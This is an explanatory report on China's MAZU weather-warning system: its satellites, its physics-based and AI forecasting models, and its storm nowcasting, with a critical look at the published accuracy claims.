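# MAZU: China's AI and satellite system for weather warnings

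## What MAZU is and how weather forecasts are made

MAZU is a weather-warning system that China's national weather service, the China Meteorological Administration (CMA), launched in July 2025. The CMA offers it to other countries, mainly developing ones. It combines satellite data, forecasts from artificial intelligence (AI) and conventional computer models, and software that helps turn forecasts into public warnings. Most public information about MAZU comes from the CMA or Chinese state media, and both have an interest in its success.

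Jiang Xinyi's article *China's Sea Goddess Has a New Job*, published on 6 November 2026 by the state-owned Shanghai outlet Sixth Tone, describes MAZU as a combination of AI forecasting models from Chinese research institutions and data from China's weather satellites. The article was prompted by a delivery of equipment to Sri Lanka five days earlier for a customised version of the system, which engineers adapt to a single country's hazards, data and language. Jiang also notes that AI models can be less accurate than conventional methods at predicting record-breaking extremes, that local weather in complex terrain is still hard to forecast, and that it is not always clear how an AI model arrives at its prediction.

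The line under Sixth Tone's headline attributes to "experts" the view that the technology "still struggles with unprecedented extremes", but the body of the article cites unnamed studies for the claim that AI can do worse than conventional methods. The only expert Jiang quotes is Niu Zeyi of the Shanghai Typhoon Institute, whose team built one of MAZU's forecasting models. Niu discusses how the models learn, what training them requires, and why they need local adjustment and human judgement, but not how they handle extremes. Pan Jinjun, the CMA's chief engineer, came closer to the headline claim when he told reporters that AI models have few samples of extreme weather to learn from and must become more reliable before weather services can fully trust them, according to China Economic Net's *Can AI Help the World Prepare for Extreme Weather?* (2026).

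### The launch and the UN initiative

The CMA launched MAZU on 26 July 2025, at the opening of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. The name stands for Multi-hazard, Alert, Zero-gap and Universal, according to China Daily's *China shares multi-hazard early warning system globally* (2025). It is also the name of a Chinese sea goddess. In *Governance and Artificial Intelligence, the Keys to an Integrated End-to-End Approach* (2025), CMA head Chen Zhenlin traces the goddess to the legend of Lin Moniang, a tenth-century fisherwoman who used her knowledge of weather and astronomy to save sailors.

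The CMA presents MAZU as its contribution to Early Warnings for All, a United Nations initiative that Secretary-General António Guterres announced in March 2022. Its goal is that early warning systems should protect every person on Earth by the end of 2027. The plan rests on four "pillars", each with a lead agency, which UNDRR's *Early Warnings for All* sets out:

- Disaster risk knowledge, or knowing which hazards threaten which people and places. The UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) leads this.
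- Detection, monitoring and forecasting of hazards, under the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN's weather agency.
- Dissemination, which means getting the warning to the people at risk. The International Telecommunication Union is in charge.
- Preparedness to respond, under the International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies.

The goal is still some way off. In November 2026, 136 countries, or 70 per cent of the total, reported having a warning system that covers several hazards, according to Global Issues' *From Japan to Rwanda, early warnings are saving lives* (2026), a reprint of a UN News story. The widest gaps are in the least developed countries, small island states and countries in conflict. According to the same story, the UN found that disaster mortality is 6.1 times lower in countries with substantial to comprehensive systems than in countries with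 limited to moderate ones. However, countries with fuller warning systems also tend to have sturdier buildings and better hospitals, so warnings probably do not explain the whole difference.

On paper, China's offer covers all four pillars. At the launch, Zeng Qin, then head of the CMA's international department, divided it into "soft methodology" and "hard technology" (slides, Zeng 2025, *China's Action on the "Early Warnings for All" Initiative Powered by AI*). The soft part consists of Chinese administrative practice and training, and mostly serves the first and last pillars. Under one protocol, for example, emergency managers get an urgent phone call when a high-level alert goes out and must take countermeasures at once. The hard part serves forecasting and dissemination, and is what most people mean by MAZU.

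### The parts of MAZU

Even the hard part is a package. China Economic Net contrasts it explicitly with a standalone AI weather model. Its main components are these:

- The Fengyun satellites, which the CMA operates, supply cloud images and other measurements from around the globe.
- CMA-GFS is the CMA's global physics-based model. It computes the future atmosphere from equations of motion, heat and moisture, a method that also goes by the name of numerical weather prediction.
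- The AI weather models are neural networks that have learned from past weather. The CMA's own family all have names beginning with *feng*, "wind": Fenglei follows violent, short-lived storms, Fengqing makes global forecasts up to 15 days ahead, and Fengshun predicts longer-term trends, as the CMA engineer Zhang Tianhang explains in People's Daily Online's *AI-powered weather warnings reach across the globe* (2026).
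- Warning software drafts bulletins and advice. The best-known example is MAZU-Urban, an AI agent for city hazards from the Shanghai Meteorological Service and partners, which uses large language models (the technology behind chatbots) to write guidance for particular roles and disasters.
- The cloud service is a website on which forecasters anywhere can see satellite data, forecasts and draft warnings together. The heavy computing happens on remote servers, so a slow internet connection will do.
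- Customised versions fit the system to one country. Pakistan's includes local radar data and a tool for floods from glacial lakes; Jordan's supports warnings in Arabic.

The CMA has also begun to offer MAZU as hardware. The equipment that went to Sri Lanka is a portable computer that runs the platform on site, with or without a cloud connection, according to Global Times' *China's Mazu early weather warning box makes global debut* (2026). The article also reports that eight countries have a customised version and more than 50 have tried the cloud service. A separate device, the MAZU-FengYun Satellite AI Box, receives Fengyun data and analyses them locally. The CMA announced it in July 2026, according to WMO's *CMA unveils MAZU-FengYun Satellite AI Box to boost global early warning capabilities* (2026).

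Tropical Cyclone Maila, in April 2026, illustrates how the parts work together. As it approached Papua New Guinea, meteorologists could follow it in Fengyun images on the cloud service and compare the CMA-GFS forecast of its path, winds and rain with Fengqing's. Chinese meteorologists also sent Papua New Guinea's weather service a report on the likely effects on the capital, Port Moresby, with recommendations. Ruben Wamuni, a meteorologist there, told China Economic Net that the AI model had accurately captured the strengthening and weakening of the wind, though this is one user's account of one storm rather than a measured score.

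Claims about "MAZU" are easy to misread because the name covers so much, and a figure may describe only one component. Zeng's slides alone list standard, urban and agricultural versions and two regional ones. Good results for Fengqing are not evidence that the advice MAZU-Urban drafts is sound, and a fast AI model does not ensure that people are evacuated quickly.

### From observation to forecast

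Weather forecasts start with measurements of the atmosphere. Ground stations, balloons, ships, aircraft, radars and satellites collect these continuously, and countries exchange them freely. According to WMO, a few centres with supercomputers turn the data into global forecasts, which then pass down to regional and national weather services. MAZU is a new supplier within this system. Its selling point, as Gong (2025) argues in *China's Climate Early Warning AI System*, is that a poor country can have modern forecasts without building a supercomputing centre. But MAZU cannot supply missing measurements, and WMO reports critical gaps in surface and upper-air observations across Africa and in parts of the Pacific and Latin America.

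The next step is data assimilation. A forecast model divides the atmosphere into a three-dimensional grid and needs starting values for wind, temperature, pressure and humidity at every point. Observations are far too sparse to provide them all, so forecasters take a short forecast made a few hours earlier, which covers every point, and correct it with the new observations. They give more weight to whichever source is likely to be more accurate.

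Suppose the earlier forecast puts the temperature at some point at 20°C, with a typical error of 2 degrees, and a thermometer there reads 23°C, with a typical error of 1 degree. If the two errors are independent, the best weight for the thermometer is 2² / (2² + 1²), or 0.8. The blended estimate is

20 + 0.8 × (23 − 20) = 22.4°C.

Real systems do this for millions of values at once and also spread each correction to neighbouring points. Meteorologists call the result the analysis. Where there are no observations nearby, the analysis is almost the same as the old forecast.

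The forecast itself comes next, and the two kinds of model make it differently. A physics-based model such as CMA-GFS applies its equations to the analysis to work out how each grid point will change over the next few minutes, then repeats this until it reaches the day in question. This takes a great deal of computing. *Applications of Artificial Intelligence Models in Weather Forecasting* (Lai, 2025), a primer from the Hong Kong Observatory, gives two main reasons why such forecasts are never exact: the equations need approximations, especially for small and fast-changing things such as thunderstorms, and the atmosphere is chaotic, so small errors at the start grow with time.

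An AI weather model skips the equations. Niu compares it with a chatbot: one learns patterns in language, the other learns how the atmosphere evolves. In a typical design, what it learns is a function *f* that takes the state of the atmosphere now, *x*(*t*), and returns the state six hours later:

*x*(*t* + 6 hours) = *f*(*x*(*t*)).

To forecast further ahead, the model uses its own output as the new starting point. Applying *f* twice gives a 12-hour forecast, and applying it 40 times gives a ten-day one. Errors accumulate here too, since any mistake in one step becomes part of the input for the next.

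The function comes from training on a reanalysis, a consistent reconstruction of past weather that scientists make by running a single modern assimilation system over decades of old observations. The usual choice is ERA5, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which goes back to 1940. For example, a computer might feed the network the reanalysis for noon on a past day, compare the output with the reanalysis for six that evening, and adjust the network's internal numbers to shrink the difference. After a very large number of these adjustments, the network predicts well on days outside its training data. Once trained, it also runs far faster than a physics-based model and needs far less computing power.

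AI models still depend on physics-based ones. A physics-based model helps produce a reanalysis by filling in what nobody measured. Most AI models also start each forecast from an analysis prepared by a physics-based system, although some research groups are now trying to work from raw observations. A reanalysis contains only weather that has already happened, so there is concern about how well AI models can forecast record-breaking extremes.

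### Lead time and probability

Lead time is the time between issuing a forecast and the moment it describes. A forecast issued on Monday morning for rain on Tuesday morning has a lead time of 24 hours. Lead times for sudden storms are much shorter. According to Chen, China's public warnings of severe thunderstorms and similar weather in 2023 came an average of 43 minutes before the event was first observed.

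Monday's forecast can be deterministic or an ensemble. A deterministic forecast gives a single outcome without probabilities, such as 60 millimetres of rain. An ensemble forecast is a set of forecasts, usually from slightly different starting states, all consistent with the observations. If 10 out of 50 forecasts show more than 100 millimetres, the chance of passing 100 millimetres is about 20 per cent. If the town's drains fail at 100 millimetres, its mayor needs to know that chance, which the deterministic forecast doesn't give.

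The distinction matters for AI because training commonly rewards a small average error. When it is unclear whether a storm will pass north or south of a city, the forecast with the smallest average error is a weaker, blurred storm in between, which will not happen. Chen calls this the "smoothing effect" of data-driven models and says the CMA is prioritizing AI ensembles with physical constraints to overcome it.

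### From forecast to warning

A global forecast still needs local correction. One grid cell can be tens of kilometres wide, so a valley town and the ridge above it may have the same value. If the model has regularly been 2 degrees too warm for the town in past winters, forecasters can subtract 2 degrees. In practice, they use statistical methods or machine learning to find subtler biases. Niu's team does this work with local weather agencies, improving the datasets and arranging independent evaluations.

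Models often disagree, so forecasters then have to decide which to trust. Those at the Hong Kong Observatory weigh models by past performance, stability from one run to the next, and how well they match the latest observations. They have good reason to use both AI and physics-based models. Lai reports that in 2024 the AI models were generally better at predicting the tracks of tropical cyclones, while the physics-based models were better at predicting their strength. MAZU's cloud service displays physics-based forecasts from China, Europe, the United States, Germany and Japan alongside Fengqing and a European AI model, with more than 20 tools for comparing them, according to Yang (2026), in *China's Global Meteorological Early Warning Support Platform*.

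The last step is the warning, which may draw on an impact-based forecast. This kind of forecast predicts both the weather and its effects on people, transport or crops, such as 100 millimetres of rain and the underpass it will flood. MAZU's software can draft the warning text. But under WMO's rules, each country's own meteorological service is the official source of weather warnings, so forecasters in Colombo or Port Moresby decide whether to issue one there, regardless of who built the model they use.

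## How Fengyun satellite data enter the forecasts

Fengyun measurements can enter a forecast in three ways. Forecasters or software can read the cloud images, a physics-based model can assimilate the measurements, or an AI system can take in the measurements and make the forecast itself. All three are limited because the satellites measure cloud tops and the upper air much better than rain and wind at the ground.

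### The satellites and their orbits

China has 10 Fengyun satellites in orbit and makes their data available to 141 countries and regions, according to Xinhua's *China unveils first Fengyun satellite AI models for extreme weather* (2026). Global Times' *China unveils AI models to assist Fengyun meteorological satellites* (2026) reports that MAZU's services reach the same number. That figure probably refers to access to the satellite data, since far fewer countries have tried MAZU's cloud service.

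The geostationary Fengyun-4 satellites orbit 35,786 km above the equator at the rate the Earth turns, so each stays over one spot and can observe the same storm all day. Most Fengyun-3 satellites orbit at 836 km and pass close to both poles. As the Earth turns beneath it, one of these satellites can cover almost the whole planet, but it passes over most places only about twice a day.

Fengyun-4B has been the main geostationary satellite since May 2024. Fengyun-4C launched in December 2025 and was still being commissioned in April 2026, according to its WMO *Satellite* page. *FY-4C Mission Status* (Lu, 2025) compared the two before the launch. The table combines Lu's figures with those of the CMA's National Satellite Meteorological Center (NSMC). The resolutions listed are for the point directly below the satellite, and resolution gets coarser towards the edge of its view.

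| | Fengyun-4B | Fengyun-4C |
|---|---|---|
| Position over the equator | 105°E | 133°E |
| Imager channels | 15 | 19 |
| Time to scan the full disc of the Earth | 15 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Finest visible detail, main imager | 0.5 km | 0.25 km |
| Infrared detail, main imager | 2–4 km | 1–2 km |
| Infrared sounder detail | 12 km | 8 km |
| Sounder time for 5,000 × 5,000 km | 45 minutes | 45 minutes |

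WMO's *Instrument* page for 4C's imager still lists 15 minutes for a full-disc scan. If the 10-minute figure is right, 4C matches the European and Japanese satellites in NSMC's *FY-4 Series* comparison, which lists 5 minutes for the American ones. For smaller areas, 4B has a separate rapid imager that takes a picture every minute, and 4C's main imager can do the same between full scans.

These positions suit Asia and the western Pacific better than Africa. WMO's coverage maps include places where the satellite is at least 15 degrees above the horizon, which works out to about 67 degrees of longitude on either side of the satellite along the equator. 4B's coverage therefore starts at about 38°E and includes only the eastern edge of Africa, while 4C's starts much further east. An older satellite at 79°E, Fengyun-2H, covers more of the continent, but WMO lists access to it as limited. African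 users of MAZU probably have to rely more on Fengyun-3 and on other countries' satellites.

The newest Fengyun-3 satellite is 3H, which China launched in September 2025 to replace the eight-year-old 3D. It crosses the equator at about 2 p.m. local time, according to NSMC's *FY-3H Satellite* page. Besides an imager and an infrared sounder, it carries microwave instruments, which the Fengyun-4 satellites lack. Microwaves pass through most cloud, so these instruments can measure air temperature inside a storm system. The temperature sounder's readings are coarse, each covering a patch 33 km across.

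On 29 October 2026 the NSMC released the data products of both new satellites. 中国青年网's *风云三号 H 星、四号 C 星数据产品正式对外发布* (2026) lists 9 basic datasets and 31 quantitative products for 3H, and 6 basic datasets and 71 quantitative products for 4C. Most forecasters want the quantitative products because they give physical quantities, such as temperature or rain rate, instead of raw readings.

### From radiation to temperature and humidity

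An imager measures the strength of radiation in several wavelength bands, or channels. Everything emits infrared radiation, and warmer things emit more. At a wavelength of 10.8 micrometres the gases in the air absorb very little, so radiation from the sea or a cloud top escapes to space almost unchanged. Software then works out how warm a perfect emitter would have to be to produce the measured radiation:

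*T* = *c*₂ / [*λ* ln(1 + *c*₁ / (*λ*⁵*L*))].

Here *L* is the measured radiation, *λ* is the wavelength, and *c*₁ and *c*₂ are physical constants. Meteorologists call *T* the brightness temperature. For thick cloud it is close to the real temperature of the cloud top. At this wavelength, sea at 27°C emits about eight times as much radiation as a storm top at −70°C.

Cloud height can be estimated from the temperature of the cloud top. If the air cools by 6.5°C per kilometre, a cloud top at −70°C above a sea at 28°C is about 15 km up. The height of thin cloud is harder to estimate because some radiation from the warmer surface below passes through it, making the cloud seem warmer and lower than it is. Measurements at other wavelengths help correct for this.

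The Fengyun-4 imagers measure humidity with a different set of channels, at roughly 6 to 7.5 micrometres, where water vapour absorbs strongly. Radiation from the ground rarely escapes at these wavelengths, so the radiation that reaches the satellite comes from a higher layer, above which there is too little vapour to block it. That layer is lower and warmer in dry air than in moist air, so a warmer reading usually means drier air. The imagers have three such channels, for vapour at high, middle and low levels, but WMO rates this type of instrument as useful for humidity only in the middle of the troposphere, the layer that contains most weather.

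Three channels are too few to determine temperature and humidity throughout a column of air, because different combinations of the two can produce the same readings. An infrared sounder gives a more detailed profile by splitting the radiation into more than 1,600 narrow channels, each most sensitive to a slightly different height. Lu cites average errors for 4B's sounder of about 0.9 degrees for temperature and 8 per cent for humidity. These figures apply at pressures of 130 to 400 hectopascals (hPa), or about 7 to 15 km up, well above the weather that people feel.

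### What the satellites miss

Thick cloud blocks infrared radiation from below, so an infrared imager over a typhoon measures only the cloud top. Rain estimates from these images are indirect because they infer rainfall from how cold the cloud top is. A cold, high top suggests a strong thunderstorm and heavy rain, but low, warm clouds can also produce a lot of rain, especially over mountains. WMO notes that the method works mainly for convective rain (rain from thunderstorms) and needs calibration against microwave data.

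Wind data have a similar problem. Software can track a cloud or a patch of water vapour from one image to the next and calculate its speed, but this gives the wind at that height, which may be very different from the wind in the streets below.

The CMA's older satellite product for ground temperature works only under clear skies. A newer one uses Fengyun microwave readings to cover all of China daily at 5 km resolution, even under cloud, according to 高 (2026), in *风云卫星中试平台发布，打通气象卫星科技成果业务转化“最后一公里”*. Forecasters have also begun trials of a rain-rate product that merges data from several instruments, and used it during Typhoon Dolphin. Fengyun-3G carries a rain radar, but the satellite flies at only 407 km and its radar covers a narrow strip on each pass. It will therefore miss most storms at their peak, so forecasters still need ground radars and rain gauges.

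### Images read by forecasters and by AI

The oldest way to use a weather satellite is to look at its images. Typhoons pass over few ships or buoys, so forecasters judge a typhoon's strength largely from the shape of its clouds, how cold the cloud tops are and how clear the eye is.

On 29 October 2026, the CMA released an AI model that automates part of this work by interpreting typhoon cloud images, and another that predicts severe thunderstorms up to four hours ahead. The typhoon model uses more than 20 kinds of satellite product and covers seven types of storm feature. It runs every 15 minutes and writes an analysis in 27 seconds. *首批风云气象卫星极端天气AI模型发布* (余, 2026) reports that the model combines AI algorithms with a large language model, which suggests that image analysis and writing are separate steps.

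The text covers the storm's position, strength, internal structure, effects on wind and rain, and likely development. Han Bowei, an engineer at the NSMC, stresses the three-dimensional pattern of temperature, a main influence on whether a typhoon strengthens. According to China Daily's *AI models for extreme weather forecasts built* (2026), the model has already analysed the strength, wind radius and rainfall of Typhoon Surigae.

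The CMA gave no accuracy figure for the model at the launch, and the reports by Xinhua, China Daily and Global Times contain none. The reports don't give the average error in the storm's position or wind speed, or say how often forecasters had to correct the text. Surigae shows how the model is used but was not a test of its accuracy. A proper test would compare a season of the model's estimates with the values meteorologists settle on afterwards, when all the observations are in.

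In response to worries about AI inventing things, Han says the model displays the images and data behind each conclusion so forecasters can check it. This is useful, particularly with a language model involved. But a conclusion can be based on a misreading of the right image, and a forecaster following several storms may not check every 15 minutes. The model's speed also matters less than it seems, because Fengyun-4B takes 15 minutes to complete a full scan. A more likely benefit is that nobody has to go through 20 products by hand.

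### Assimilation into a physics-based model

A satellite measures radiation, not the temperatures and humidities that a physics-based model needs. Assimilation systems usually get round this by working backwards. They take the earlier short forecast, calculate what the satellite would have measured if that forecast were right, and compare the result with the real measurement. For one humidity value *x*, the system looks for the *x* that makes this sum smallest:

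*J*(*x*) = (*x* − *x*ᵦ)² / *σ*ᵦ² + (*y* − *H*(*x*))² / *σ*ₒ².

Here *x*ᵦ is the earlier forecast, *y* is the measured brightness temperature, and *H* is the calculation that turns humidity into a brightness temperature. The two *σ*'s are the typical errors of the forecast and the measurement. The first term grows as *x* moves away from the earlier forecast, and the second grows as the brightness temperature calculated from *x* moves away from the measured one. Together they weigh the errors as in the thermometer example above. In a real system *x* stands for millions of values, and the method is called three-dimensional variational assimilation.

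In *Improving Typhoon Predictions by Integrating Data-Driven Machine Learning Models with Physics Models*, Niu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested the method with Fengyun-4B data on Typhoon Doksuri, which struck China in July 2023. They used the Shanghai Typhoon Institute's regional physics-based model and adjusted its large-scale patterns towards those of Pangu-Weather, an AI weather model. They ran this hybrid with and without the satellite data from four start times 12 hours apart, for 120 hours each.

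Niu and colleagues used satellite data from the high-level and low-level water-vapour channels. They left out the third, mid-level channel because it overlaps with both. They also used only clear-sky measurements, so the data could directly correct the humidity of the air around the typhoon, but not of the cloudy storm itself.

Before assimilation, the satellite's brightness temperatures were mostly lower than the model's, which suggests that the model's air was too dry. Afterwards the differences centred on zero. That shows that the assimilation worked as intended, though not that the forecast got better. On the forecast itself, the results were modest:

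- The typhoon's predicted track hardly changed.
- Intensity forecasts improved by an average of 2.2 per cent over the hybrid without satellite data.
- This brought the hybrid's intensity forecasts roughly level with those of the ordinary regional model, which had no help from AI. The hybrid without satellite data had been worse.

So the satellite data made up for a loss of accuracy that came with the hybrid. Niu and colleagues write in their plain-language summary that the data "greatly improves" intensity forecasts, which seems too strong for a difference of 2.2 per cent. The sample is also only four forecasts of one storm, all started within 36 hours of each other. They probably share many errors, so a difference of this size could be due to chance.

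The experiment is still relevant because the institute's operational model already assimilates these channels in real time. The experiment used only a small part of the data from Fengyun-4B, and Niu and colleagues name the infrared sounder as a next step. The result does not show how much Fengyun data help CMA-GFS, the global model in MAZU.

### Observations fed directly to an AI system

FuXi Weather, a research system from Fudan University and partners, makes its own analysis instead of taking one from a physics-based system. Sun, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *FuXi Weather*, describe a cycle that repeats every six hours:

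1. Software places raw brightness temperatures on a global grid with cells of 0.25 degrees, about 28 km at the equator, and marks the cells that have no data.
2. A neural network combines these with FuXi's own earlier forecast and produces an analysis. It uses observations from three hours before the start time to four hours after it.
3. Two further networks turn the analysis into a ten-day forecast, which also supplies the earlier forecast for the next cycle.

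The network learns the link between radiation and weather from examples, so nobody has to write the calculation *H* by hand. To check what it had learned, Sun and colleagues raised one reading near Typhoon Doksuri by 5 degrees. The network's output then showed drier air at about the right heights and further downwind, as expected from the physics.

The observations come from five microwave instruments on three satellites, plus a small amount of data from navigation-satellite signals that bend as they pass through the atmosphere. Only one of the satellites, Fengyun-3E, is Chinese; the others are American and European. For comparison, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) uses about 90 satellite instruments.

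In a one-year test, FuXi Weather's forecasts started with larger errors than ECMWF's main physics-based forecast, but had smaller errors after two to three days for humidity and after seven or eight days for the height of pressure surfaces, which shows the large-scale pattern of highs and lows. Sun and colleagues counted a forecast as useful while its predicted departures from normal weather had a correlation of at least 0.6 with the actual ones. By that measure, FuXi Weather's forecasts stayed useful longer than ECMWF's for 7 of 15 variables and equally long for 6. The margin could be small, as with the pressure pattern about 5.5 km up (9.5 days against 9.25).

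In central Africa, FuXi Weather's forecasts of temperature near the ground, sea-level pressure and wind at about 1.5 km reportedly stayed above the 0.6 threshold for all ten days, while ECMWF's stayed above it for only about two. If this is right, it matters a great deal for countries with few weather stations. But Sun and colleagues scored FuXi Weather against the ERA5 reanalysis, which it had learned to reproduce, and ECMWF's forecast against ECMWF's own analyses. Both references depend heavily on a model where measurements are scarce. A comparison with the region's own weather stations would be much more convincing.

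The system is also weak near the ground. At 850 hPa, about 1.5 km up, its analyses of temperature and wind had larger errors than 42-hour FuXi forecasts started from ERA5. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the limited information that satellites provide about low altitudes. When the system used observations alone, without its own earlier forecast as an input, its forecasts of the pressure pattern stayed useful for 8.25 days instead of 9.5. The system runs without a physics-based model, but it inherits the errors of the one used to produce ERA5.

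### The MAZU-FengYun Satellite AI Box

Many countries can obtain satellite data but lack the bandwidth, computing power or specialists to use them, according to Meteorological Technology International. The CMA designed the AI Box, which combines hardware and software, for these countries.

The box can receive data over a good internet connection, directly from the satellites through a Fengyun ground station, or through CMACast, the CMA's satellite broadcasting system. The CMA also offers a field version of the setup for emergencies. A service with a dish should be able to keep receiving images when its internet connection is slow or down, as long as a suitable satellite is in view.

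The AI models run on the user's own equipment (edge computing), so users do not have to send large files to a remote server and wait for the results. The box combines the satellite data with forecast products and local observations to make products for local use, according to Xinhua's *China releases AI toolbox for Fengyun satellite applications* (2026). The forecast products presumably still come from a large centre elsewhere, so the box reduces a country's dependence on outside connections without ending it.

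The launch announcement does not name the AI models in the box, give their accuracy, or explain how satellite estimates are weighted against local rain gauge readings. The weighting could make a big difference because gauges and radars measure what the satellites miss.

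## Forecasting storms a few hours ahead

Thunderstorms are too small and too brief for global models to follow. Convective storms, which include thunderstorms and heavy showers, range from about 2 to 200 km across, according to *Four-hour thunderstorm nowcasting using deep diffusion models of satellite* (2024), the preprint behind the CMA's newest storm model. Fengqing, MAZU's global AI model, has a 25 km grid and gives a forecast for every sixth hour, as Bi and Dai (2025) report in *Breakthrough progress and scientific value of artificial intelligence in weather forecasting*. A storm 10 km across fills about an eighth of a grid cell and could form, flood a neighbourhood and dissipate between two forecast times.

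Regional physics-based models can use finer grids, but they are slow. *Deep learning and the weather forecasting problem* reports that numerical models usually take several hours to run, by which time a storm may be over. So to predict the next few hours, forecasters rely on nowcasting, which starts from the latest radar or satellite images.

### Extrapolation and its limits

The simplest nowcast moves the latest image along its recent path. Software compares successive images to find out how fast each feature is moving and in which direction (a technique called optical flow), then assumes that nothing will change:

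*I*(*x*, *t* + *h*) = *I*(*x* − *uh*, *t*).

Here *I* is the image value, such as rain intensity, at place *x* and time *t*. The feature's velocity is *u*, and *h* is the lead time. If a band of rain is 30 km west of a town and moving east at 40 km/h, the forecast arrival time is 45 minutes later.

This works for about an hour. Its weakness is that it preserves every storm exactly as it was in the last image, whereas the rain at a given place can change for two reasons:

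∂*I*/∂*t* = −*u*·∇*I* + *s*.

The first term on the right is rain moving in or out. The second, *s*, is rain growing or decaying on the spot, which extrapolation sets to zero. If the band of rain dies out after half an hour, the town gets a false alarm. If a new storm forms directly above the town, the forecast misses it because the last image contains no storm to move.

A neural network can learn typical patterns of growth and decay from past storms. Early networks had a different fault. They predicted light rain accurately, but their forecasts became blurry at longer lead times, as *Skilful precipitation nowcasting using deep generative models of radar* (Ravuri, Lenc and colleagues, 2021) describes. This is the smoothing effect again. Suppose that in two hours a given spot is equally likely to be clear ground at 20°C or covered by a storm top at −60°C. The forecast with the smallest average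 squared error is −20°C, which corresponds to a mid-height cloud that will not occur in either case. Both of China's main nowcasting models are designed to avoid this blurring.

### How to score a nowcast

The usual score is the critical success index (CSI), which Chinese meteorologists often call the threat score. It divides the map into small squares and counts three things: hits, where the forecast had a storm and one occurred; misses, where a storm occurred without a forecast; and false alarms, where the forecast storm did not occur. Then

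CSI = hits / (hits + misses + false alarms).

With 60 hits, 30 misses and 30 false alarms, the CSI is 60/120, or 0.5. A perfect forecast scores 1.

The formula leaves out squares where the forecast correctly showed no storm, because there are so many of them. If the map in this example has 10,000 squares, the forecast is right in 99.4 per cent of them. A forecast that never showed a storm would be right in 99.1 per cent, but its CSI would be zero.

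A small error in a storm's position can lower the CSI a lot. Suppose a storm covers a four-by-four block of 4 km squares. If the forecast gets its size and shape exactly right but its speed wrong by 4 km/h, the forecast storm drifts one square farther from the real one every hour.

| Lead time | Error in position | Hits | Misses | False alarms | CSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 4 km | 12 | 4 | 4 | 0.60 |
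| 2 hours | 8 km | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0.33 |
| 3 hours | 12 km | 4 | 12 | 12 | 0.14 |
| 4 hours | 16 km | 0 | 16 | 16 | 0 |

A small error in speed is therefore enough to reduce the score to zero within four hours, even if the storm never grows or weakens. Real forecasts also have to account for storms forming and decaying. A forecaster who only needs to know whether a district will have a storm would still find the four-hour forecast quite good. With squares 48 km wide, all four forecasts could count as hits, so a CSI means little without the size of the squares, the lead time and the definition of a storm.

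### The Fengyun severe-convection model

The storm model that the CMA released on 29 October 2026 first forecasts cloud images, then finds the storms in them. According to a brief CMA description reported by Global Times, the model takes two hours of Fengyun-4 observations, separates the movement of large cloud systems from the birth and decay of smaller ones, and forecasts four hours ahead. China Daily links it to a 2025 study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). That study is the published version of the 2024 preprint, and its model is called DDMS, for "deep diffusion model of satellite data". The team came from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST), the Harbin Institute of Technology and the CMA.

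DDMS works in these steps:

1. It takes two hours of infrared images, or about eight images at 15-minute intervals. Each point in an image is a brightness temperature, and rapid cooling is a sign of a growing storm. A cloud top rising at 5 metres per second gains 4.5 km between two images, which would make it about 29 degrees colder.
2. One branch of the network produces a single, deterministic forecast of the coming images.
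3. A second branch models the random part of the clouds' development, which the first cannot pin down. The Standard's *HKUST develops AI model to warn of severe weather* describes this division into two branches.
4. Another network goes through the predicted images and marks the convective clouds, according to Meteorological Technology International.
5. The output is a map for every 15 minutes of the next four hours, covering about 20 million square kilometres of China and its surroundings.

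The CMA's "large systems" and "smaller ones" probably correspond to the two branches. Large cloud systems move fairly predictably, so a deterministic forecast can handle them, but exactly where a small cell will form is largely a matter of chance.

The second branch is a diffusion model, the type of AI behind many image generators. In training, software takes a real satellite image *x*₀ and mixes it with random noise *ε*:

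*x*ₖ = √*a*ₖ · *x*₀ + √(1 − *a*ₖ) · *ε*.

As the step number *k* rises, *a*ₖ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0, so the image gradually disappears into the noise. The network learns to reverse this. To make a forecast, it starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, guided by the recent observations, until a plausible image remains. In the example of the clear patch, a diffusion model would produce either a storm or clear ground rather than the lukewarm cloud in between. Different starting noise gives different storms, so the method could also supply an ensemble. But the launch reports mention no probabilities, and a forecaster looking at one sharp image may take a storm's position to be more certain than it is.

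Research elsewhere supports the choice of method. Afzali Gorooh, Delle Monache and colleagues at the Scripps Institution of Oceanography in California built a diffusion model for the same kind of image (*Deterministic nowcasting of geostationary satellite infrared brightness temperature*, 2026). According to a summary from their research centre, CW3E, the model kept much more fine detail than the deep-learning models they compared it with and, unlike optical flow, did more than move existing cloud textures along.

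### What the DDMS scores mean

According to HKUST, the team trained DDMS on Fengyun-4A images from 2018 to 2021, then tested it on data from May to August of 2022 and 2023. Testing on later years is good practice because the model could not have memorised those storms. The preprint compares DDMS with four other methods. The rivals HKUST names include PySTEPS, a software package that extrapolates, and two neural networks, PredRNN v2 and NowcastNet.

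DDMS performed best. According to the preprint, its CSI was about 2 to 7 per cent higher than the runner-up's on 4 km squares and 5 to 12 per cent higher on 16 km squares. For the published version, HKUST reports a gain of more than 15 per cent at 48 km. (The Standard reported this as "48 square kilometers", but a square 48 km wide covers about 2,300 square kilometers.) The larger gains at coarser scales suggest that DDMS is better at predicting that a district will have storms than at predicting exactly where they will occur.

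For lead times of two to four hours, HKUST reports gains of 3 to 16 per cent, averaging 8.26 per cent. These appear to be relative gains, in which case DDMS would have a CSI of about 0.325 where a rival had 0.30. The improvement is real but modest for what HKUST calls a breakthrough.

The absolute scores matter more to a forecaster. In the preprint, the monthly CSI ranges from about 0.27 to 0.40. If misses and false alarms are equally common, a CSI of 0.27 means that the model catches about 43 per cent of the stormy squares, and that the same share of its forecast storms is right. At 0.40, both figures are about 57 per cent, so even in a good month, over 40 per cent of the predicted storm area would be in the wrong place or at the wrong time.

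Han Bowei, the NSMC engineer, told China Daily that the model can predict "the occurrence, development and intensity" of severe convective weather four hours ahead. The published evidence supports the narrower claim that DDMS predicts clouds. The marked areas are convective clouds, which may or may not produce hail, damaging winds or a flood. Testing the predictions against rain gauges, wind measurements or lightning would come closer to measuring what the public needs to know.

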